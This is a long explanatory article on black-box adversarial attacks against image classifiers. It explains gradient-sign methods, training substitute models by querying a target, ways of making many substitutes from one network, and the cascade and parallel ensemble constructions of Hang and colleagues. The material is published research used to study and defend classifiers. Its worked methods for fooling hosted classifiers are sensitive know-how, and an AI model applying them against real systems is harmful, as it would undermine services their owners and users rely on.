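# Ensembles of Substitute Models in Black-Box Adversarial Attacks: Cascade and Parallel Constructions Compared

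## What is a black-box attack, and why does it need substitutes?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose outputs depend on a very large number of weights adjusted during training. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would notice little or no change. In a black-box attack, the attacker makes such inputs without seeing the architecture or weights of the target, the classifier under attack. Attackers commonly do this by altering a picture to fool a substitute, another model that they do have, and hoping that the same altered picture also fools the target.

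An attacker with several substitutes has to decide how to combine them. *Delving into Diversity in Substitute Ensembles and Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Hang, Han and Li, 2018) compares two ways to do this. In the "iterative cascade ensemble", the attacker alters a picture using one substitute, then alters the result using the next, and so on. In the "stack parallel ensemble", they alter the original picture separately with each substitute and then merge the results.

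In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked a demonstration app for image recognition without access to its model. They altered a photograph labelled "washer" by various amounts, printed the clean and altered versions, and pointed a phone running the app at the prints. The app recognised the clean print as a washer but mislabelled the altered ones.

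To a computer, the photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three colour values between 0 and 255. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most the attacker may change any of these values. With ε = 16, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136. This is a limit on the L∞ norm of the change. Some papers instead limit the L2 norm, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to budgets of 16 or less, because people see changes of that size as faint noise, if they see them at all. Papers that scale colour values to run from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 16/255.

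An untargeted attack on the washer photograph succeeds if the classifier returns any label other than "washer", while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. The difference matters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with many closely related classes, where an untargeted attack may succeed just by changing the label from one breed of sled dog to another.

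### Three kinds of access

Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, sort attackers by what they can learn about the target. A "white box" attacker has full access and knows the architecture and every weight. An attacker with only query access can send inputs to the target and observe the outputs. An attacker with no access cannot query the target while preparing the attack, and so has to make examples that fool most models of the relevant kind. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also lists white-box evasion, black-box evasion and transferability separately in its taxonomy of attacks.

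Some services answer a query with a probability for each label, while others return only the top label. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) call attacks that use the numerical outputs "score-based" and attacks that use only the label "decision-based".

An attacker can obtain substitutes with or without querying the target. In the queries-only setting, the attacker can query the target, record its answers and train a model on the resulting pairs, as Hang and colleagues do. With no contact at all, the attacker can download a public ImageNet classifier or train a classifier on the data that the target's owner probably used.

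The labels in the literature blur the distinction between public models and query-trained substitutes. Wang and colleagues define a transfer-based attack as one that requires no interaction with the target. This definition fits public models well but query-trained substitutes only partly, since the attacker needs the target to train the substitute but can then craft any number of examples without it. The two cases also differ in difficulty, because a substitute trained on the target's answers carries information about that target that a public model lacks. Transfer rates from query-trained substitutes therefore cannot be compared directly with those from public models.

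An attacker with full access to the target classifier would attack it directly. The efficient methods all rely on the gradient of the target's loss, which is a number that measures how badly the classifier's output fits the correct label. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise it. For every colour value in the picture, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss, and how steeply. Calculating this gradient requires the target's weights, which a black-box attacker does not have, so the attacker uses the gradient of a substitute model instead.

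An attacker who can query the target can instead search for an adversarial example by trial and error on the target itself. Kurakin and colleagues write in the competition report that this direct search generally takes much longer for each example but avoids having to train a substitute first. It may therefore suit an attacker who needs only a few examples. Direct search is impossible for an attacker who cannot query the target.

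### From the gradient to the altered picture

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Write x for the original picture, y for its correct label, J for the loss and x* for the altered picture. Then

$$x^{*} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} J(x, y)\right)$$

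The method uses only the sign of the gradient. It adds the full budget ε to each colour value where an increase would raise the loss, and subtracts ε where a decrease would.

Such a crude step works because pictures contain so many values. Suppose a classifier multiplied each of n values by a weight and added up the products. If the weights have average size m, a sign step with budget ε shifts the sum by ε·m·n. A picture of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours has 268,203 values. With weights of average size 0.01 and a budget of 0.007, the sum shifts by nearly 19, although no single value changes by more than 0.007. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the step to work. With a budget of 0.007, the method changed the label that GoogLeNet, a well-known ImageNet network, gave to a photograph. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten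 digits with values between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.25 raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio turned this single large step into several small ones. Their iterative version, I-FGSM, starts from the original picture and repeats

$$x^{*}_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x^{*}_{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} J(x^{*}_{t}, y)\right)\right\}, \qquad x^{*}_{0} = x$$

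Here α is the step size. Clipping keeps each value within ε of the original and between 0 and 255. They used α = 1 and chose the number of steps by a rule that gives 20 when ε = 16. Because the attacker recalculates the gradient after every step, the path can follow the curvature of the loss surface.

The momentum version, MI-FGSM, comes from Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. It keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps according to that total:

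$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_{t} + \frac{\nabla_{x} J(x^{*}_{t}, y)}{\lVert \nabla_{x} J(x^{*}_{t}, y) \rVert_{1}}, \qquad x^{*}_{t+1} = x^{*}_{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The running total starts at zero, and μ sets how much of it is kept from one step to the next. With μ = 0, the method reduces to I-FGSM. Dividing by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, puts the gradients from different steps on the same scale. With α = ε/T and T steps, the total change to the picture cannot exceed the budget. All three methods have targeted versions, in which the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

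Dong and colleagues explain why they expect momentum to help in black-box attacks. A single FGSM step assumes that the loss rises linearly, so over a large distance it "underfits" the substitute. I-FGSM greedily follows the current gradient at each step and can end up at a local maximum specific to that substitute, where it "overfits". Momentum keeps a running total of the gradients, which smooths out changes of direction that only a single step's gradient would justify.

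The figures in the table support this. Each is the percentage of altered pictures that a model misclassified. The first three columns of figures come from Dong and colleagues, who made their examples on Inception v3, and the last three from Wang and colleagues, who made theirs on ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. ViT is a vision transformer, a different design from the convolutional networks in the other columns.

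| Method | Inception v3 (substitute) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |

An attack's performance on the substitute is a poor guide to its performance on the target. I-FGSM almost always fools its own substitute but does worse than the one-step method, FGSM, on every other model. Adding momentum keeps the near-perfect score on the substitute and, for Inception v4, more than doubles I-FGSM's score on the target. In the first row, FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-16 more often than they fooled ResNet-50.

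Hang and colleagues build their ensembles from FGSM and a slower method, the L∞ attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). FGSM fixes the budget and pushes the loss as high as it can, while Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that produces the wrong label. Directly penalising the largest change to any colour value fails because the penalty affects only one value at a time. As the optimiser reduces that change, another grows to take its place, and the search oscillates.

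The remedy is to penalise every change that exceeds a threshold, so that the optimiser has to shrink all the large changes together. Once all of them lie below the threshold, the attacker lowers it by a tenth and starts the next round from the current picture. The search ends when the optimiser can no longer get every change below the threshold. The attacker expresses the colour values through the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth function that stays between −1 and 1, so they always remain within their legal range.

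The attack also has a confidence setting, κ. At κ = 0, the optimiser may stop as soon as the wrong label's score equals the highest score among the other labels. With a larger κ, the wrong label's score must be ahead. This lead is unnecessary for fooling only the model in hand, but it is useful in a black-box attack because an example that only just fools the substitute has no margin for differences between the substitute and the target. Hang and colleagues report results over a range of κ for this attack, much as they vary the perturbation size for FGSM.

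### Why an example made on one model fools another

Transferability is the tendency of adversarial examples made on one model to fool others. In their competition report, Kurakin and colleagues write that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the two models, the data and other factors.

Adversarial examples are usually said to transfer between models because the models have similar decision boundaries. A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per colour value. A classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface between them. An adversarial example is a point that the attacker has pushed across this boundary. If two models have boundaries in nearly the same place, a push across one will usually carry the point across the other.

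In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how close two models' decision boundaries are. They moved from a test image in a straight line towards an adversarial example and recorded how far they went before each model changed its answer. The difference between the two distances is the inter-boundary distance. For a pair of neural networks trained on MNIST, the first boundary was 1.64 units away on average (in L2 distance), and the average gap between the boundaries was 0.32. Their attack moved each image by 5 units, so on these averages it crossed both boundaries in less than half that distance.

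Even along a line from the image towards a randomly chosen point, rather than in an adversarial direction, the gap between two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either one for most pairs. This was true although logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network are quite different kinds of model.

The push can also go in many directions. For a fixed length of push, the rise in loss depends, to a first approximation, on how well the push lines up with the gradient, and the alignment need not be close. Tramèr and colleagues prove that if an alignment of α is enough (on a scale where 1 is perfect), then up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions will work, provided the picture has that many dimensions. At α = 0.15, that makes 44. On a pair of simple MNIST networks, they found about 44 such directions per image on the first model, of which about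 25 also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, the figures were about 15 and 2. Broad regions of this kind make overlap between models likely, so transfer is easier to explain than it would be if adversarial examples were isolated points.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that separately trained models end up with similar boundaries because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the same linear classifier, and therefore share its weaknesses. They made adversarial examples on a deep network and, among those that both it and a simpler model got wrong, measured how often the two gave the same wrong label. A linear model matched the deep network 84.6% of the time, and a radial basis function network, which is far from linear, matched it 54.3% of the time. They accept that their explanation does not cover every shared mistake. The review *Adversarial Examples in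 Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a related proposal that classifiers relying on the same weak features of the data will fail together when an attacker disturbs those features.

Adversarial examples made on one model do not always fool another, even when both models are accurate and vulnerable to such examples. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by building a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

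*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that compute the same function but encode it differently in their inner layers. Any change to the input that fools one also fools the other, because their outputs agree on every input. A change made directly to the inner layers of one generally does not transfer to the other. In experiments on ten image classifiers with the same architecture but different random starting points, attacks on the input transferred and attacks on the inner layers mostly did not. A black-box attacker can change only the input, which suggests that a substitute has to respond to input changes as the target does but can differ from it internally.

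Pairs of models differ widely in how far they meet that condition. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), 98% of attacks transferred between models whose features had closely similar geometry, but only 5% transferred between models trained on data without any correlation between features. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that the kind of similarity that matters depends on the attack. A shared backbone (the main body of the network) had the larger effect for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for a variant of the Carlini–Wagner method. This is a problem for an attacker with no contact with the target, who does not know its backbone or training data and so cannot tell in advance which of the available substitutes is the right one.

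Hang and colleagues argue for using several substitutes on the grounds that an example that crosses the boundaries of three is more likely to cross the target's as well. They describe this as shortening the distance between the substitutes' boundaries and the target's. The boundaries themselves don't move, but using several substitutes changes the direction in which the example is perturbed, and so changes the distance between boundaries along that direction. The argument also assumes that the substitutes differ from one another, since three copies of one model would share a single boundary and the extra copies would add nothing.

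### Success rate and transfer rate

Hang and colleagues score their attacks with two rates. Suppose the attacker has k substitutes, F₁ to F_k, and makes n adversarial examples. Write O for the target, and let 𝟙(·) equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{Success rate} = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left(F_j(x_i^{*}) \neq F_j(x_i)\right)$$

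$$\text{Transfer rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left(O(x_i^{*}) \neq O(x_i)\right)$$

If an attacker alters 100 pictures and they change the answers of three substitutes 95, 90 and 85 times, the success rate is 270 out of 300, or 90%. If the same pictures change the target's answer 40 times, the transfer rate is 40%. The attacker can calculate the success rate from the substitutes alone, but the transfer rate requires the target's answers, which an attacker with no contact with the target does not have.

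Later papers use the names differently. Wang and colleagues define the "attack success rate" as the target's error rate, which corresponds to Hang and colleagues' transfer rate. A reader who compares a success rate from 2018 with an attack success rate from 2026 is therefore comparing performance on the attacker's own models with performance on someone else's.

The transfer rate and the attack success rate are similar but not identical. Hang and colleagues compute the transfer rate by comparing the target's answer on the altered picture with its answer on the original. Wang and colleagues compute the attack success rate by comparing the target's answer on the altered picture with the correct label. If a target misclassifies 10 of 100 clean pictures and the attack has no effect, the transfer rate is 0% and the attack success rate is 10%. The two measures agree if the experimenter starts only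 with pictures that the target classifies correctly.

### Bagging, boosting and stacking

Machine learning had methods for combining models long before researchers attacked several models at once, and the attack literature has borrowed their vocabulary. For example, *A New Ensemble Method for Concessively Targeted Multi-model Attack* (2019) names its attack after bagging and stacking, terms that originally referred to methods for training classifiers to make fewer mistakes.

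Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", trains several classifiers on different random samples of the same training set. Each sample is as large as the original but can contain repeats, so in a large training set a typical sample leaves out about 37% of the examples. The classifiers then vote or average their predictions, which helps because their errors can cancel out. If k classifiers made independent errors of equal variance, averaging would divide that variance by k. The more their errors coincide, the less averaging helps.

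Boosting trains classifiers one after another. In AdaBoost, the best-known version, every training example starts with the same weight. After each round, the algorithm raises the weights of the examples that the latest classifier got wrong and lowers the others, so repeating those mistakes adds more to the next classifier's weighted error. The classifiers then vote, with more weight given to the more accurate ones. A classifier with a weighted error rate of 10% gets a vote of about 1.10, and one with 40% gets about 0.20. A cascade attack also works sequentially, but it doesn't reweight training examples or take a vote. The "boosting" in the title of the momentum paper by Dong and colleagues is unrelated to this method and means strengthening.

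Stacking trains models in two layers. The first-layer classifiers, often of different kinds, each make a prediction. A meta-model takes those predictions as input and learns from labelled examples how much to rely on each classifier. Practitioners usually train it on predictions for examples the first layer has not seen, because a classifier that had memorised its training data would otherwise look more reliable than it is. The stack parallel ensemble of Hang and colleagues also ends with an extra model, which receives the merged output of the others. But that output is an image, and the extra model is another substitute, which the attacker has already trained to imitate the target.

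## How does an attacker obtain several substitutes?

Hang and colleagues get their substitutes by querying the target, whereas most later papers use public classifiers. Because training a classifier takes substantial resources and the number of public ones is limited, researchers have also found ways to turn one trained model into dozens.

### Training substitutes on the target's answers

An attacker needs labelled pictures to train a substitute. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) notes that this is straightforward for an attacker who already has a large dataset, while an attacker without one must build it by querying the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed how to do this when the target returns only its top label.

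Querying every possible picture would in principle give a perfect copy of the target, but even a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 256⁷⁸⁴ versions. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying random noise. The substitutes failed to learn from it, probably because noise looks nothing like the pictures that the target normally receives. Their method therefore starts from a few realistic pictures and works outwards:

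1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten pictures of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for pictures.
3. Send the pictures to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on the labelled pictures.
5. Make one new picture from each existing one, add the new pictures to the set and go back to step 3.

The fifth step is Jacobian-based augmentation. Write S_ρ for the set of pictures after ρ rounds, F for the substitute and Õ(x) for the label that the target gave to picture x. Then

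$$S_{\rho+1} = \left\{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(J_F(x)[\tilde{O}(x)]\right) : x \in S_\rho\right\} \cup S_\rho$$

The Jacobian J_F(x) is a table of how much each of the substitute's outputs changes when each colour value changes. The attacker uses only the row for the label that the target gave, and moves every colour value by λ in the direction that raises the substitute's score for that label. The calculation resembles FGSM, but the attacker uses it here to get the target's label for the new point. If that label is different, the substitute has misplaced the boundary, and the next round of training can use the new point to correct it.

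The set doubles in every round, so n seeds lead to n·2^ρ queries after ρ rounds, or 6,400 for 100 seeds and six rounds. After a few rounds, the attacker can slow this growth by augmenting only a fixed number of randomly chosen pictures each time. Ten rounds then take 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. Papernot and colleagues also reverse the sign of λ every few rounds, because colour values that keep moving the same way soon reach the end of their range. In one test, this raised the substitute's agreement with the target from 78.01% to 89.28%.

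For their main experiment, they uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier automatically and revealed neither its architecture nor its weights. This target was 94.97% accurate. They then attacked it twice, once with 150 MNIST digits from outside its training set as seeds and once with 100 digits they drew on a laptop's trackpad. After six rounds, the two substitutes classified 81.20% and 67.00% of test digits correctly, which is poor for MNIST. But the target misclassified 84.24% and 78.72% of the digits altered with a budget of 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1).

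A substitute's accuracy did not reliably predict how well its adversarial examples transferred. In a second experiment, on German traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 500 seeds and 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as those from substitutes with 1,000 seeds and 71.42% accuracy, and sometimes better.

The substitute's architecture had more effect. Papernot and colleagues tried nine designs against a digit classifier with a perturbation budget of 0.4. The target misclassified 61% to 76% of the adversarial examples from the six designs with convolutional layers, but only 43% to 54% of those from the three without. The best design was a copy of the target's own. An attacker who wants varied substitutes can therefore change the number and size of the layers with only a moderate drop in the misclassification rate, but should keep the convolutional layers.

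Papernot and colleagues repeated the attack on digit classifiers they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services. They used only 800 queries per target, and their substitute was a logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's 88.94%. Amazon's documentation showed that its classifier was also a logistic regression, which helps explain the higher figure.

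These results showed that the attack could work on a remotely hosted classifier, but they are weak evidence of how well it would work today. The targets were small digit classifiers set up by the researchers, and a budget of 0.3 is nearly five times the 16/255 often used on ImageNet. Attacking the target directly has also become a serious alternative. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, estimate the target's gradient from queries. They report success rates similar to those of white-box attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

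Hang and colleagues extend Papernot and colleagues' method by training several substitutes, each with its own architecture and synthetic dataset. The datasets would diverge even if they started from identical seeds, because each round of augmentation uses the Jacobian of the substitute being trained. The cascade requires k substitutes, while the parallel construction requires k + 1 because an additional model has to process the merged image.

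At 6,400 queries per substitute, a cascade with k = 3 would take 19,200 queries and a parallel ensemble would take 25,600. The attacker could save queries by training several substitutes on the same labelled pictures, but those substitutes would probably be more alike.

### Using public models

Researchers usually test attacks built on public ImageNet classifiers by holding one network back. For example, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) jointly attack five of six networks from the ResNet and Inception families and count how often the resulting images fool the sixth.

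In such a test, the substitutes and the target usually differ in architecture but have learned from the same photographs and use the same list of labels, so the attacker has the target's own training data. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* that this is unrealistic, since companies often publish the type of model they use but rarely their labelled data. They give the example of a hospital that uses a classifier to judge pain from patients' faces. Someone seeking drugs could collect pictures of faces and train a substitute, but would probably not know which of the many medical pain scales the hospital uses.

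To test how much this matters, Richards and colleagues trained substitutes and targets with the same architecture, giving each model half of the original training data. They varied how many classes and training examples the substitute and target had in common. A lack of shared data could make the attack much less successful, but success did not vary with overlap as they had expected, and the pattern differed between datasets. An attacker who guesses that half the data overlaps therefore still doesn't know how well the attack will work.

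An attacker who is unsure which classes the target has can repeat the attack on the substitute many times, hiding a random selection of the substitute's output classes each time, and average the resulting perturbations. The averaged perturbation relies less on any single class that the target may not have, such as a second breed of dog.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) report in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that adversarial examples often transfer between models with different training sets, provided that the models perform the same task. However, the results of Richards and colleagues cast doubt on whether transfer rates measured among ImageNet networks hold for a private classifier trained on its own photographs and labels.

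### Making many models from one

Li and colleagues note that attacks entered in competitions generally combine at most ten networks because of the computation required. Each ResNet-50 network in the experiments below, for example, was trained for 130 epochs, or passes through the ImageNet training set. Other methods produce many substitutes with less computation, and they all start from a single architecture.

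A ghost network is a slightly damaged copy of a trained network, which the attacker creates during the attack and then discards. Li and colleagues damage networks in two ways. For networks such as Inception v3, they use dropout, which sets a random fraction Λ of the values passing between layers to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. Engineers normally use dropout only during training and in a few places, but Li and colleagues apply it throughout the trained network because they found that switching on the existing dropout layers did not help.

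For residual networks such as ResNet-50, they alter the skip connections. Each block in such a network computes a function F of its input x_l and adds the input back, so that the input "skips" past the block. In a ghost network, the attacker multiplies the skipped input by a random number:

$$x_{l+1} = \lambda_l \, x_l + F(x_l), \qquad \lambda_l \sim U[1-\Lambda,\ 1+\Lambda]$$

Setting Λ = 0 gives the original network. Li and colleagues set Λ for each network so that accuracy fell by about 10%. For ResNet-50, this meant multipliers between 0.78 and 1.22. For Inception v3, dropping 0.6% of the values was enough, because the damage accumulates from layer to layer.

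Ghost networks need no training or storage. An iterative attack that uses a different ghost network at each step takes hardly any longer than an attack on a single network.

Li and colleagues measured diversity by comparing the probabilities that pairs of networks gave for the same pictures. Three ghosts of one ResNet-50 differed from each other at least as much as three independently trained ResNet-50s did. This measure may overstate the ghosts' diversity, because the damage that creates them also makes them less accurate, and two networks that make different random mistakes will disagree even if they have learned the same thing.

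*LGV* (Gubri, Cordy and colleagues, 2022), short for "large geometric vicinity", changes the weights instead. It trains an already trained ResNet-50 for ten more epochs and saves the weights four times per epoch. This gives 40 models for less than 7.7% of the compute used in the original training. Five epochs work nearly as well against most targets.

The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each update, is the important setting. Training normally lowers it over time so that the weights settle. LGV keeps it constant at 0.05, half its original starting value, which is high enough to push the weights out of the region where they had settled. The 40 models together are 70.83% accurate, compared with 76.14% for the original. Much lower rates weakened the attack, perhaps because the new models stayed too close to the original. At a rate of 1, training became chaotic and the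 attack mostly failed.

A simpler option is to add random noise to the original weights. This barely affects accuracy but produces weaker substitutes than ghost networks or LGV. Against another ResNet-50, with a budget of 4/255, adversarial examples from the original model succeeded 45.3% of the time, compared with 60.6% for noisy copies, 63.9% for ghost networks and 95.4% for LGV.

Ghosts and LGV models are usually worse substitutes on their own than the network they come from. In experiments by Li and colleagues, examples made on one ghost of ResNet-50 fooled other networks 8.4% of the time, compared with 16.3% for examples made on the original network. Using ten ghosts in turn raised the rate to 23.4%, so the advantage must come from using several different models.

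Gubri and colleagues suggest that flatness also helps LGV's adversarial examples transfer to the target. If the target's loss surface looks like the substitute's but is slightly shifted, a picture at the top of a narrow peak on the substitute's surface may miss the target's peak, while one on a broad hill will probably still have a high loss on the target. They found that the loss was much flatter around LGV's weights than around the original weights, and that the resulting adversarial examples lay on broader hills.

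Flatness can't be the whole explanation, because individual LGV models were flatter than the original and still usually did worse. The directions in which the 40 models differ also matter. When Gubri and colleagues added scaled-down versions of these differences to an independently trained network, it was on average 10 percentage points better as a source of adversarial examples than the same network with random noise added.

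### Sampling from a distribution of models

Before LGV, the same group had approached the problem statistically. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Transferable Adversarial Examples from Bayesian Neural Networks*, start from the fact that training is partly random. The initial weights and the order of the training pictures are both random, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. To an attacker who knows the architecture and training data, the target is one draw from a distribution of possible networks. They argue that this distribution is close to the Bayesian posterior p(w|D), which gives the plausibility of each set of weights w in light of the training data D. The best perturbation δ is then the one that minimises the average probability of the correct label y across the distribution:

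$$\delta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w|D)}\left[\,p(y \mid x+\delta, w)\,\right]$$

Nobody can calculate this average exactly for a large network, so the attacker averages over a sample of weights. Gubri and colleagues draw the sample with a training method called cyclical stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (cSGLD). Each cycle starts with a high learning rate, which moves the weights to a new region. The rate then falls, the algorithm adds noise to the updates, and the attacker saves the weights at intervals. On ImageNet, five cycles of 45 epochs gave 15 models. Adversarial examples made with these models transferred about as well as those made with four to six independently trained networks, which would have taken 2.5 to 3.5 times as much computation.

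This reasoning depends on the attacker knowing the target's training set, which Richards and colleagues consider unrealistic. It depends less on knowing the architecture, because the attacker can run cSGLD on several architectures and combine the models. In most of the tests by Gubri and colleagues, this also improved transfer to a held-out architecture.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, replace the fixed collection of models with a Gaussian distribution over weights, centred on one trained network. The attacker draws new weights at every step, so the number of substitutes is unlimited. The simplest version just adds random noise to the trained weights and requires no further training.

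Li, Guo and colleagues improve on this with ten epochs of fine-tuning, which adjusts the central weights so that the loss stays low even after the most harmful small change to them. Each update requires two gradient calculations instead of one. Fine-tuning also makes the sampled models more reliable. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the worst of 100 samples rose from 90.59% to 91.91%. On that dataset, I-FGSM examples made on the original network fooled six other networks 43.06% of the time on average. Sampling raised this to 57.36% without fine-tuning and 78.98% with it.

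The table compares the training cost of these methods for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Method | Training required | Models obtained | How the models differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 130 epochs per model | One per run | Starting weights and order of training pictures |
| Ghost networks | None beyond the first model | Unlimited | Random damage to one network |
| LGV | 10 epochs beyond the first model | 40 | Weights from further training of one network |
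| cSGLD | 225 epochs in total | 15 | Weights from five training cycles |
| Gaussian sampling | 0 or 10 epochs beyond the first model | Unlimited | Random noise around one set of weights |

Variants of one network can be more useful than a few different architectures. Li, Guo and colleagues attacked four ImageNet architectures together and fooled seven other networks 46.58% of the time on average. With sampled variants of a single fine-tuned ResNet-50, they reached 92.21%. Adding a second architecture, MobileNet, raised this only to 93.11%.

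Independent training can still give better results when the attacker has enough compute. On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues compared cSGLD with four independently trained networks per architecture, which took four times as many epochs to train. Under an L∞ budget, the independent networks transferred better to all five held-out architectures. The gap was small for the residual networks but about 11 percentage points for VGG-16, which has no skip connections, unlike most of the substitutes.

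## How do the cascade and parallel constructions work?

After training several substitute models, an attacker must use all of them to turn one image into a single adversarial example. The cascade and parallel constructions differ mainly in when the attacker combines the substitutes' contributions.

### The iterative cascade

The cascade in *Delving into Diversity in Substitute Ensembles and Transferability of Adversarial Examples* starts with a picture x, its correct label y and k trained substitutes in a fixed order. With FGSM as the basic attack, the attacker proceeds as follows:

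1. Add Gaussian noise to the picture.
2. Calculate the gradient of the first substitute's loss at the noisy picture and take an FGSM step.
3. Pass the altered picture to the second substitute, calculate its gradient there and take another step. Continue in this way to the k-th substitute.
4. Return the result to the first substitute and begin another round.
5. Stop after ρ rounds and keep the picture that came from the k-th substitute.

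Write J_j for the loss of substitute j, s for the step size and x*_j for the picture after that substitute's step. Within each round,

$$x^{*}_{j} = x^{*}_{j-1} + s \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} J_j(x^{*}_{j-1}, y)\right), \qquad j = 1, \dots, k$$

and the last picture, x*_k, becomes the starting picture x*_0 of the next round. Every gradient after the first therefore belongs to a picture that earlier steps have already altered.

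The noise comes from R+FGSM, a variant of FGSM that randomly perturbs the image before calculating the gradient. Hang and colleagues also set a second constant to half the perturbation size. R+FGSM normally uses half of the allowed perturbation for noise and half for the gradient step, so the constant probably sets the same split here.

In this cascade, the number of rounds equals the number of substitutes, so three substitutes take 9 steps and five take 25. Adding substitutes therefore also adds steps, and if the attack gets stronger, either change could be the cause.

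The steps can also add up to more than the budget allows. Nine steps of size s could change a colour value by 9s if they all moved it in the same direction. To stay within the budget, the attacker can clip the picture after each step, as in I-FGSM, or divide the budget among the steps in advance.

If all k substitutes were the same model, the cascade would be I-FGSM with kρ steps and a random start. Hang and colleagues likewise treat I-FGSM as an ensemble of identical substitutes.

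The Carlini–Wagner attack runs a complete optimisation on each substitute in turn, instead of taking a single step. The untargeted version lowers the correct label's score until another label leads by the margin κ, and a larger lead does not improve the objective. If the incoming picture already fools a substitute by this margin, the attack on that substitute does not change it further to cause misclassification, whereas FGSM always takes a full step.

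The result then depends on which picture the attacker measures the change from. If it is the incoming picture, the smallest change is zero, so the picture passes through unaltered. If it is the original, the optimiser may shrink the changes that earlier substitutes made.

In a journal version, *Ensemble adversarial black-box attacks against deep learning systems*, Hang, Han and colleagues (2020) call the cascade "selective". The name suggests that the attacker chooses its members from a larger pool, whereas the 2018 procedure uses all k substitutes. Choosing would make sense given their 2018 finding that varied substitutes transfer better, because the attacker could leave out near-duplicates.

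### The stack parallel ensemble

In the parallel construction, the attacker again adds noise to the picture, then attacks it separately with each of the first k substitutes. This gives k altered pictures, which the attacker merges by a linear combination. The extra substitute, number k + 1, then attacks the merged picture, and the result is the final adversarial example:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j \, x^{*}_{j}, \qquad x^{*} = x_{\text{mid}} + s \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x} J_{k+1}(x_{\text{mid}}, y)\right)$$

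The weights c_j need to add up to 1, because adding three pictures without weights would make the result about three times too bright. Equal weights are the simplest choice.

With FGSM and equal weights, merging averages the substitutes' changes to each colour value. Suppose three substitutes each move a value up or down by s. If all three move it in the same direction, the merged value moves by s. If two move it up and one down, it rises by s/3. The merged picture therefore changes least where the substitutes move values in different directions.

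The extra substitute then strongly affects the result. If its step is also of size s, it can cancel or reverse any change from the vote, since that change is never larger than s. For example, if the first three substitutes raise a value by s/3 and the extra substitute lowers it by s, the value ends up 2s/3 below where it started. The first k substitutes affect how far each value moves, but they can't make it move in the opposite direction to the final step. A smaller final step would give them more influence.

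In the cascade, by contrast, each substitute takes ρ steps of the same size, so no single step can outweigh all the others. However, the later substitutes work on images that the earlier ones have altered.

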